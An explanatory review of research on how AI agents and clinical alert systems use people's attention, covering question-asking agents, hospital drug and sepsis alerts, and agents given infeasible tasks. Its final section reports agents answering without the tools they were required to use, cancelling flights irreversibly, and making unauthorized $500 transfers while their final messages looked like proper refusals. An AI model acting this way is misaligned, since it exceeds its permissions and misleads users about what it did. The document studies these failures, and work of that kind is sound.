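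At the same caps, this memory-guided review cut attention cost by a further 13%, mainly because agents asked 11% fewer questions. Reward fell by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the questions with a value score of 4 or less, but only 5% of those that scored 8 or more.

The memory was essential. Without it, the model's review removed good and bad questions at similar rates, and the agent earned less than one with a plain cap and the same attention cost. In the telecom tests, GPT-6 Astra often asked again which phone line the customer meant. The rate of these repeated questions was 36% with review alone, 18% when the reviewer could see more of the recent conversation, and 1% with the full memory.

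In online shopping, the review blocked questions it should have let through because it treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, if a page listed the available waist sizes, the review might block the question of which size the shopper wanted. With the review, agents learned 22.6% of the requirements shoppers had withheld, compared with 28.3% under a plain cap.

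Even agents with no cap on questions obtained only 31.1% of the missing information. On these tasks, users lost more from questions the agent failed to ask than from unnecessary questions it did ask. The attention cost doesn't include the loss from unasked questions because it covers only those asked. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how much of the missing information an agent obtains and the quality of its questions.

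They also tried a stricter review for the shopping tasks, in which the model had to give a concrete reason for every block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. In a follow-up with three models, reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2. The same rule appeared to lower reward in retail during development, so they did not use it there.

### How far to trust the attention cost

The main evidence for the formula is that it agreed with people's judgments of effort 75% of the time. That figure comes from only two annotators and 60 pairs of conversations, and the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 85%. Nearly all of the agreement came from the value score. Readability alone predicted the annotators' choices 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, although the paired conversations differed little in readability.

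Ranking conversations is also easier than measuring effort, and the test doesn't show that a question with a cost of 2.4 takes almost twice as much effort as one with a cost of 1.3. The annotators read finished transcripts rather than answering an agent's questions while trying to write a report.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that judged the questions, agreed with human annotators on about 90% of the comparisons in a separate check. Grok 4.6, a judge from another company, agreed on 77% for question value. On a sample of questions that both models scored, the memory-guided review improved value by 3.5 points out of 100 according to GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was 0.7 points according to Grok, and could be zero. The drop in the number of questions doesn't depend on either judge.

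The simulated customers are a bigger limitation. They reply immediately and have no other work to get back to. How much they disclose can also reverse a result. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a cap of one question, the memory-guided review raised reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Nobody knows which behavior is more realistic. Habituation can't appear in such a study, so the study can't test whether people would answer a rare question more carefully than a frequent one.

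### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues start from a different problem. For example, a procurement manager has several agents, each buying something different. One agent needs to know the longest delivery time she will accept. The answer may be in records of earlier orders, or only she may know it.

The model divides time into short periods. In each one, an agent can search the records or do independent work, meaning the parts of its task that don't need the missing answer, such as working out what each supplier would charge with shipping. It can also submit a question without using any working time. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. While a question waits, the agent can keep searching, and if it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The model assigns a penalty to each period of delay, each search, each question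 submitted and each answer given. If the agent withdraws a question, the manager still gets the notification but doesn't spend time answering.

How long should an agent keep searching? Write p for the chance that the answer is in the records at all, and α for the chance that a single search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

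The numerator is the chance that the answer is in the records, that the first k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance that the first k searches fail for any reason. If p is 0.8 and α is 0.5, the first search has a 0.40 chance of succeeding. The next search's chance falls to 0.33 after one failure, 0.25 after two and 0.17 after three, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. The probability that they contain it starts at 0.80 and drops to 0.33 after three failures.

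Suppose this agent has finished its other work and is waiting for the manager to answer its question. She is available half the time, so her answer will take two periods to arrive on average. Each period of delay costs 1 and so does an answer, so finding the information now saves 2 in delay and 1 for the answer, or 3 in total. If a search costs 0.6, it is worth trying while she is away as long as its chance of success is above 0.2. The agent should search up to three times.

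### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to bother the manager than an agent with none.

The table gives expected total costs for one agent in their model. Each period of delay, submitted question and answer costs 1, and each search costs 0.1. The manager is available half the time, the records contain the answer half the time, and one search shows whether they do. "Ask first" means submitting the question immediately, then searching if the manager turns out to be away and the rules allow it.

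| Situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |
| One period of other work left, no searching after asking | 3.60 | 4.00 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching for an answer before it asks. If it has one period of other work to do, it should ask first, because it can do that work while the manager answers, whereas searching would delay it. Asking first raises the chance that she has to answer from 50% to 75%.

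The gain is only 0.05, though, and it depends on the cost assigned to her time. If an answer cost 1.2 instead of 1, the two plans would cost the same. A company that underestimates the value of its manager's attention would end up with agents that ask too early but appear correct by its own accounting.

In the last row, an agent can't keep searching after it has asked. Asking first then costs 4.00, so the agent should search first. In this example, letting agents withdraw questions leads the manager to answer more often, because it makes asking early worthwhile.

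Both effects hold beyond this example. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of independent work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined. The option to withdraw lowered total cost in every setting and raised the number of answers in 19% to 40% of them.

### Which question to answer first

With several agents, a manager also has to decide which question to answer first. Wang and colleagues show that no formula for scoring each question on its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer alone will always put the right question first.

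The counterexample has three tasks whose agents have no other work left, and a person who can answer one question per period. Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of settling it. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period, and a search has a 10% chance of settling it. If A and B are the only tasks, answering A first has a slightly lower cost than answering B first (6.10 rather than 6.135).

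Adding task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and can't be settled by searching, reverses the best order for A and B. Answering B first now has a cost of 7.36, compared with 7.65 for answering A first. While the person deals with B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the next period free for C. If she started with A, both B and C would probably be left waiting for her. A score that looks at each task separately would rank A and B the same way with or without C, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

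Calculating the best plan for all the tasks together quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. The Pairwise Coordination Policy avoids this by solving only small problems exactly. It calculates the expected loss for each task if it had the manager to itself, then for each pair of tasks if they shared her. The extra loss from sharing is the pair's loss minus the sum of the two separate losses. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing but wait for a manager who is available half the time. The less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so if each period of delay adds a loss of 1, the extra loss is 2. In each period, the policy adds the separate losses and the extra losses to estimate the loss from every possible plan, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

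Wang and colleagues tested the method on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task without searching, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order.

Those three rules are easy to beat because none of them compares the burden of a search with the expected wait. The pairwise policy saved only 1.1% against a stronger baseline, which makes the same trade-offs for each task but ignores the queue for the manager. In a separate simulation, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone running three or four agents gets most of the benefit from having each agent make these trade-offs for its own task, and coordinating the agents adds little until there are many more.

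The manager's availability also matters a great deal. The rule of asking about everything without searching cost only 6% more than the optimum when she could always answer, but 60% more when she was available a quarter of the time.

The researchers also had language-model agents choose suppliers, with a scripted person answering their questions. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11% compared with ignoring the queue. That figure is an average over ten sets of tasks whose results varied widely, but the mathematical model predicted a similar saving of 9.4%. The agents made no errors in reading documents or calculating prices, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent wrongly believes it has found the answer.

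### Fewer questions or better-timed ones

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about a question on delivery times. If the manager's limit appears in an old order, the question is avoidable under Zhang and colleagues' criteria and receives an extra penalty, because the agent could have looked up the limit. In Wang and colleagues' model, asking may still be right, because the search would delay other work and might fail.

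The difference comes largely from what each study leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' measures don't penalize delay. Their simulated customer replies at once, so an agent gains nothing by asking early and working while it waits. Asking fewer questions therefore counts as an improvement as long as the task still goes well. Wang and colleagues do penalize delay, but every question in their model is clear and necessary, so there are no bad ones to remove. The person also always answers correctly, no matter how many questions they have already answered.

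Their agents also can't guess. An agent that lacks the delivery limit must find it or get it from the manager, so the model contains no rework. The agents in the capped tests had to guess once they ran out of questions, and some of the lost reward comes from those guesses. The hotel agent can book the room without asking and leave the manager to repair any mistake, so a designer would need to weigh the attention a question takes against the consequences of a wrong guess.

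The case for asking more is also narrow, because it comes mainly from a single agent with useful work to do while it waits. Across the 864 cases with several tasks, the pairwise policy needed an average of 2.53 answers per case, compared with 2.67 for the policy that ignored the queue. Zhang and colleagues' results support asking more for some agents, since the best askers earned a larger allowance. Neither set of results supports using a low question count as a target in itself.

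Neither study tests what happens when a system saves up questions from different tasks and presents them together. Wang and colleagues allow only one answer per period, though they note that people often check in on their agents and answer several questions in one sitting. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with a desktop prototype, points out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay urgent decisions. The prototype displays a question at the edge of the screen without moving the cursor to the reply box, and keeps it there until the user reads or dismisses it.

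Batching saves more time when a larger share of each interruption is spent getting back to work. Suppose each question takes the manager 4 minutes, including 3 to get back to her own work. Three separate questions take 12 minutes, while a batch of three takes 6. If getting back takes only 1 of the 4 minutes, the batch takes 10 minutes and saves only 2. Holding questions back also gives agents time to find some of the answers themselves and withdraw those questions before the manager spends any time on them.

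## Medication and sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals interrupt clinicians with warnings about dangerous prescriptions as they prescribe, because if the system held the warnings to deliver in a batch, the patient may have taken the drug by then. Doctors and nurses enter drug orders in a computerized order-entry system, which checks each order against the patient's record. It shows a warning if, for example, the new drug interacts badly with one the patient already takes. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes a version for primary care, where the doctor could then proceed, change the order, cancel it or request a laboratory test.

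In hospitals, the software checks the clinician's work, whereas a programmer checks the work of a coding agent. Both depend on someone reading a message properly and deciding what to do. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, call an alert interruptive if the clinician has to respond to it and passive if not.

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies that found override rates from 49% to 96% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to each alert because they get so many.

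### What an override rate leaves out

The rate depends on what the software records as acceptance. In Ancker and colleagues' data, a reminder counted as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the orders linked to it. A doctor who dismissed a flu vaccine reminder and then ordered the vaccine the usual way would count as having overridden it.

Many overrides are also correct. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive care clinicians override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate because the alerts are minor. At those rates, clinicians would override 756 of every 1,000 alerts with good reason and 144 without, and accept 100. Most alerts would therefore waste their time, but even if all 100 acceptances were right, clinicians would still have overridden 59% of the 244 alerts that deserved a response.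 Not every unjustified override harms a patient, because an interaction injures only some of the people exposed to it and a pharmacist may catch the order later.

Clinicians may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they already know about an exception, so *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating an override as a sign of inattention. Allergy alerts often go off for a mild past reaction or only a probable match, and clinicians in a study cited by *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* overrode 86.3% of them. Some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds admitting staff to check a patient's home medications but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

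The timing of an alert also matters, as it did for Horvitz's calendar assistant. One hospital clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had opened a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and so dismissed prompts to update the patient's resuscitation status.

Clinicians can respond selectively to alerts that are specific to the patient. Some people carry gene variants that slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory drugs, and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about such patients. Clinicians accepted 63% of them. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient already had an anti-inflammatory drug on record, but only 37 of the other 949, or 4%. Perhaps they reasoned that a patient who had taken the drug without trouble could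 take it again. This difference would not appear if clinicians were dismissing alerts without reading them, though it doesn't establish that their decisions were right.

### When reminders pile up

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which uninformative alerts make it harder to pick out the useful ones. The other is habituation, which would cause acceptance of a newly launched alert to fall over time.

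The study covered 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of community health centers, not hospitals, in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, so it had little room to fall.

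Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each extra reminder they received per visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the rate would be 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit, and with five it would be 9.8%, or 0.49. If the extra reminders themselves cause the drop, adding a fourth reduces the total number the clinician accepts.

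The study can't establish that cause, because the researchers compared clinicians who received different numbers of reminders and did not vary the number themselves. Clinicians who received more reminders also tended to see sicker patients. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but other differences may remain. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no measurable difference.

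About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders, the acceptance rate was 10% lower. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test learns nothing from seeing the same reminder again. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

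The evidence for habituation was much weaker. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly launched reminders. That one was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians had already seen thousands of others. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which responses to a new alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. By contrast, acceptance of the genetic alert stayed between 60% and 66% every year from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians can apparently keep accepting an alert for years if it gives them information they need about the patient.

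### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the diagnosis is obvious. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score crosses a threshold.

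Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find each case.

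Even that understates the effort, because doctors had often spotted the sepsis themselves. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model caught had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to examine 38 patients to find one of these, whose treatment the alert could have speeded up.

By Horvitz's threshold, if about 12% of flagged patients have sepsis, alerting is worthwhile when a correct alert does at least 7 times as much good as a false one does harm. That is easy to believe for a deadly condition. If alerts help only the 183 patients whose treatment was late, a helpful alert must do at least 37 times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm.

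Researchers usually summarize the performance of such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The Michigan result was 0.63, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found a pooled value of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

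In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

### What version 2 improved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of statistical model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

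They ran both versions on the same patients in four US health systems, covering 227,091 visits, and set the thresholds so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by version 2. Staff would therefore have to examine four to eight patients per case found with version 2, instead of seven to 14 with the original.

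The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before blood count results were available, because version 2 can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of cases at the University of Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of all cases there.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing the scores to clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, version 2 caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, and flagged 21% of all visits. At every threshold, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

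Hospitals that skip local training can still get useful predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from three Boston-area hospitals, the version without local training detected 62% of sepsis cases.

| Hospitals and period | Version | Cases caught | Visits flagged per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
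| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 33% | 8.3 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2, locally trained | 60% (set in advance) | 4 to 8 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 2, locally trained | 82% | 8.7 |
| Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 2, not locally trained | 62% | 6.9 |

Version 2 catches a much larger share of cases than the original for a similar amount of checking, even at hospitals where the last column shows little improvement. The rows are not strictly comparable because they use different definitions of sepsis, and because sepsis was more than twice as common in the 2021 Michigan data as at Mass General Brigham. A low number in the last column is easier to achieve where sepsis is more common.

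Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. The original used antibiotic orders as an input. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, version 2's AUC fell only slightly when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, and it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

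Staff can be interrupted more than once per flagged visit, because the software keeps recalculating the score and one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alarms for every correct one when they counted each hospitalization once. When they checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, they found 24 false alarms for every correct one. In the four health systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

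Hospitals could mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the total, although most of the remaining alerts would still be false. But Tuttle and colleagues found that the same mute lowered the AUC in their hourly analysis from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early, and the mute then hides the alerts closer to onset. The loss in practice may be smaller, since a nurse who saw the first alert might still be watching the patient.

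None of these 2026 evaluations measured whether the alerts helped patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that alerts based on Epic's model may help patients. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began than before. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen only because the later group included milder cases of the kind staff had missed before.

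### A block that worked too well

If clinicians dismiss most alerts, a hospital can make an important one very hard to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in a randomized trial at two Philadelphia medical centers from August 2006 to February 2007, and published the results in 2010.

They chose a drug combination that few doctors would defend for most patients. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with it makes bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

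The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first, clinicians who ordered either drug for a patient already taking the other met a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless they certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both. In the second, a pharmacist intervened, as was already the hospitals' practice.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. By that measure, 111 of 194 alerts with the block succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the comparison group (13.5%). At the comparison group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block stopped about 85 more.

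Four patients in the group with the block had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to the International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics review board stopped the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the study because the block seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical.

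Penn Medicine's announcement says the delays injured nobody, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".

These were false stops, which the trial's main measure could not distinguish from successes. It tracked whether doctors reordered within 10 minutes, so giving up on a necessary prescription counted the same as giving up on a dangerous one. Only the separate monitoring of patients revealed the difference.

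The block delayed one patient's treatment for about every 21 additional orders it stopped. To judge whether it was worthwhile, a hospital would need to know how many of those 21 patients would otherwise have bled. If a delay did as much harm as a serious bleed, the block would need to prevent a serious bleed in more than one of them. Only four delays occurred, so the true delay rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5% of alerts.

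Clinicians could get past the block, and they reordered the drug within 10 minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts, but the delays still happened. An exception procedure that is inconvenient enough to make people stop and think can also make them postpone or abandon the order. When Penn Medicine announced the results, its hospitals still had pharmacists call to discuss the prescription. These calls take more of people's time, but a pharmacist can recognize a patient who needs both drugs. About 300 patients a year were still receiving the combination, some of them for good reason.

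### Reducing alerts without losing the important ones

Hospitals can also keep clinicians' attention for the alerts that matter by tiering them, so that only the most serious alerts interrupt and the rest appear quietly or not at all. The best evidence comes from Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) sets out the plan for a trial in which the units switched to alerts tailored to intensive care at different times, in random order. After the switch, doctors saw only alerts about highly relevant drug interactions.

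*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports a trial of 9,887 patients. With the tailored alerts, patients received 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. Showing fewer alerts therefore made prescribing safer in this setting. The doctors knew which alerts they were getting, which could have affected how they prescribed, and wards with a wider mix of patients might not see the same benefit.

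Elsewhere the evidence for tiering is more limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown it to be feasible, along with requiring clinicians to justify overriding a severe alert and using software that learns which alerts a prescriber ignores and suppresses them. The last method needs stronger evidence than feasibility, because the intensive care figures suggest that clinicians override 59% of important alerts, and software that learns from those overrides could learn to hide them.

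Removing low-value alerts is simpler, but hospitals can easily misread the results. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much without the pharmacists becoming more attentive. Suppose they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts before the change, and the hospital then removed 500 that everyone overrode. They would still accept the same 70, now out of 500, and the override rate would be 86%. The change would have saved them 500 interruptions, which is useful, but it wouldn't have made any prescription safer. To find out whether attention improved, a hospital has to compare responses to the alerts it kept, before and after the change. Repeats for the same patient are a sensible place to start cutting, though a repeat may matter if the patient's condition has changed.

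Passive alerts don't interrupt the prescriber. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, 56 of which used only interruptive ones. Four tested passive alerts, and all four found better prescribing. One also found a drop in kidney damage among patients. None of the four was a randomized trial, which matters because weaker designs gave more favorable results throughout the review. Of the 13 randomized trials, 8 found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies.

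Only 10 or 11 of the studies reported patient outcomes (the review gives both numbers). Seven found an improvement, such as fewer falls or shorter hospital stays. One found more infections after surgery, an increase it described as acceptable.

A hospital can go further and show warnings only on request. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes a system that shows several types of warning only when doctors press a button to check a patient's prescriptions. Even then, many of the warnings were accurate but irrelevant to the patient. The button also relies on doctors to suspect a problem before they check, so it is better suited to routine medication reviews than to catching interactions they have never heard of.

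## AI agents given tasks that cannot be completed

An AI agent has to recognize that a task is infeasible before it can abort it, much as a doctor has to suspect a problem with a prescription before pressing a button to check it.

The hotel booking could be impossible to complete for three reasons. The agent may have no booking tool from the start. It may cancel the colleague's existing room and only then find that every other hotel is full. Or it may run out of its allotted money or computing time before it finds a suitable room. Researchers have tested agents in all three situations and found that they often continue when they should stop, though some of the tests don't count how often agents stop when the task can still be completed.

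### Tasks that are impossible from the start

Researchers testing whether agents recognize impossible tasks need tasks they know to be infeasible. Removing a tool at random isn't enough, because the agent may find another way to complete the task. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method called FeasiGen to choose which tools to remove. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt 2,327 tasks from four public benchmarks, each with a fixed list of tools. For each task the models completed, the researchers removed the tools that appeared in every successful run of that task.

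Suppose three agents book a hotel. All three use the search and booking tools, but one also checks a map before booking and another reads reviews. FeasiGen, a method for generating infeasible tasks, would remove the search and booking tools and leave the map and the reviews. The method produced 1,036 tasks intended to be infeasible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and concluded that 268 (94.7%) were. In 8 of the other 15, a remaining tool could replace the missing one, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

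The agents were clearly told to judge, before starting, whether their tools were sufficient and, if not, to reply "STOP" and name what was missing. They were also told not to try workarounds or answer from memory. The table shows how often nine models continued anyway, averaged over the four benchmarks, and the average number of tokens they used. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the usual measure of its running cost.

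| Model | False continuations | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
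| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

Runs that failed late used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. The true saving could be smaller, because the tasks on which a model stopped may have been simpler. The study also didn't measure the time someone might spend on a bad result, which matters more than a few thousand tokens.

The results varied by benchmark. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks and GPT-OSS-120B on 25.2%. False continuations were less common in larger Qwen models, but more common in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than in the 70-billion-parameter version.

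What happened after the agents continued is less clear. For every model and benchmark, the number of infeasible tasks the paper lists as "correctly completed" equals the number of false continuations. If both labels were right, every false continuation would have ended in a correct answer, and there would be no failed runs whose token counts could be averaged. The figures therefore can't show how often continuing led to a wrong result.

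Cheng and colleagues also examined 100 of these cases by hand. In 91, the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suggest it may have memorized answers from the public benchmarks. A user who got such an answer would have no easy way to tell that the agent hadn't looked anything up.

### Adding a planner

Cheng and colleagues also split the work between two models. A planner breaks down the task and lists its requirements before an executor carries out the plan. They report that this reduced the average false continuation rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

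These figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone and for the same model as executor with GPT-5.5 as its planner. GPT-5.5 alone had a rate of only 23.5%, so letting it make the decision would account for 31 of the 37 percentage points, leaving about 6 for the division of labor.

Other pairs provide better evidence that planning helps. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as planner and GPT-5.5 as executor, the pair continued on 7.3% of infeasible tasks, a much lower rate than either model had alone. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% when working alone, but the rate was 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B.

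A planner could also get a rate that low by stopping too readily, and one that rejected every task would score 0%. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so they don't know whether the improvement brought more false stops, which a buyer would want to know. They report a combined score for feasible and infeasible tasks, which reaches 67.9% for the best pairs, but for the feasible tasks they used the executor's results from working alone. This assumes that the planner never blocks a task the executor could have completed.

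### Obstacles that appear midway

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing piece of information, a failing tool or a record that contradicts another. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability p would score p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

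Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and GPT-4o came last at 33.0%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and declined 59.1% of those they should have declined. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5.

In 166 pairs, the agent could see the problem in its instructions or list of tools. In the other 97, it had to start work to find out, and by then it may already have done something irreversible. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should check that the seat is available before cancelling. Some agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable replacement and then told the user that the rebooking had failed, leaving the user with no flight. Seven of the 17 models cancelled a flight before pointing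 out that the rebooking requirements contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues use the term post-hoc abstention for cases in which an agent declines a task after it has done the damage. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have declined. But half of the tasks only asked for information, so the agent had nothing to undo. Among tasks that required an action, the rate was about 4% on average, 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In the simulation, both models also made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing.

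In these cases, the agent's final message can look just like a proper refusal. A company that counted refusals from messages alone would record the cancelled flight as a success, so Liu and colleagues also checked the log of actions.

The opposite problem was more common. In 17.8% of the runs, the agent took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. The person may then assume the work is done, or have to read the log to find out why it isn't. In another 19.7%, the agent went ahead without objecting.

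Agents declined most reliably when they lacked a necessary tool. They handled both tasks correctly in 67% of those pairs, compared with 28% of the pairs that involved conflicting evidence. FeasiGen's tasks may therefore test the easiest kind of obstacle to recognize. Whether the obstacle was visible from the start had no measurable effect on difficulty.

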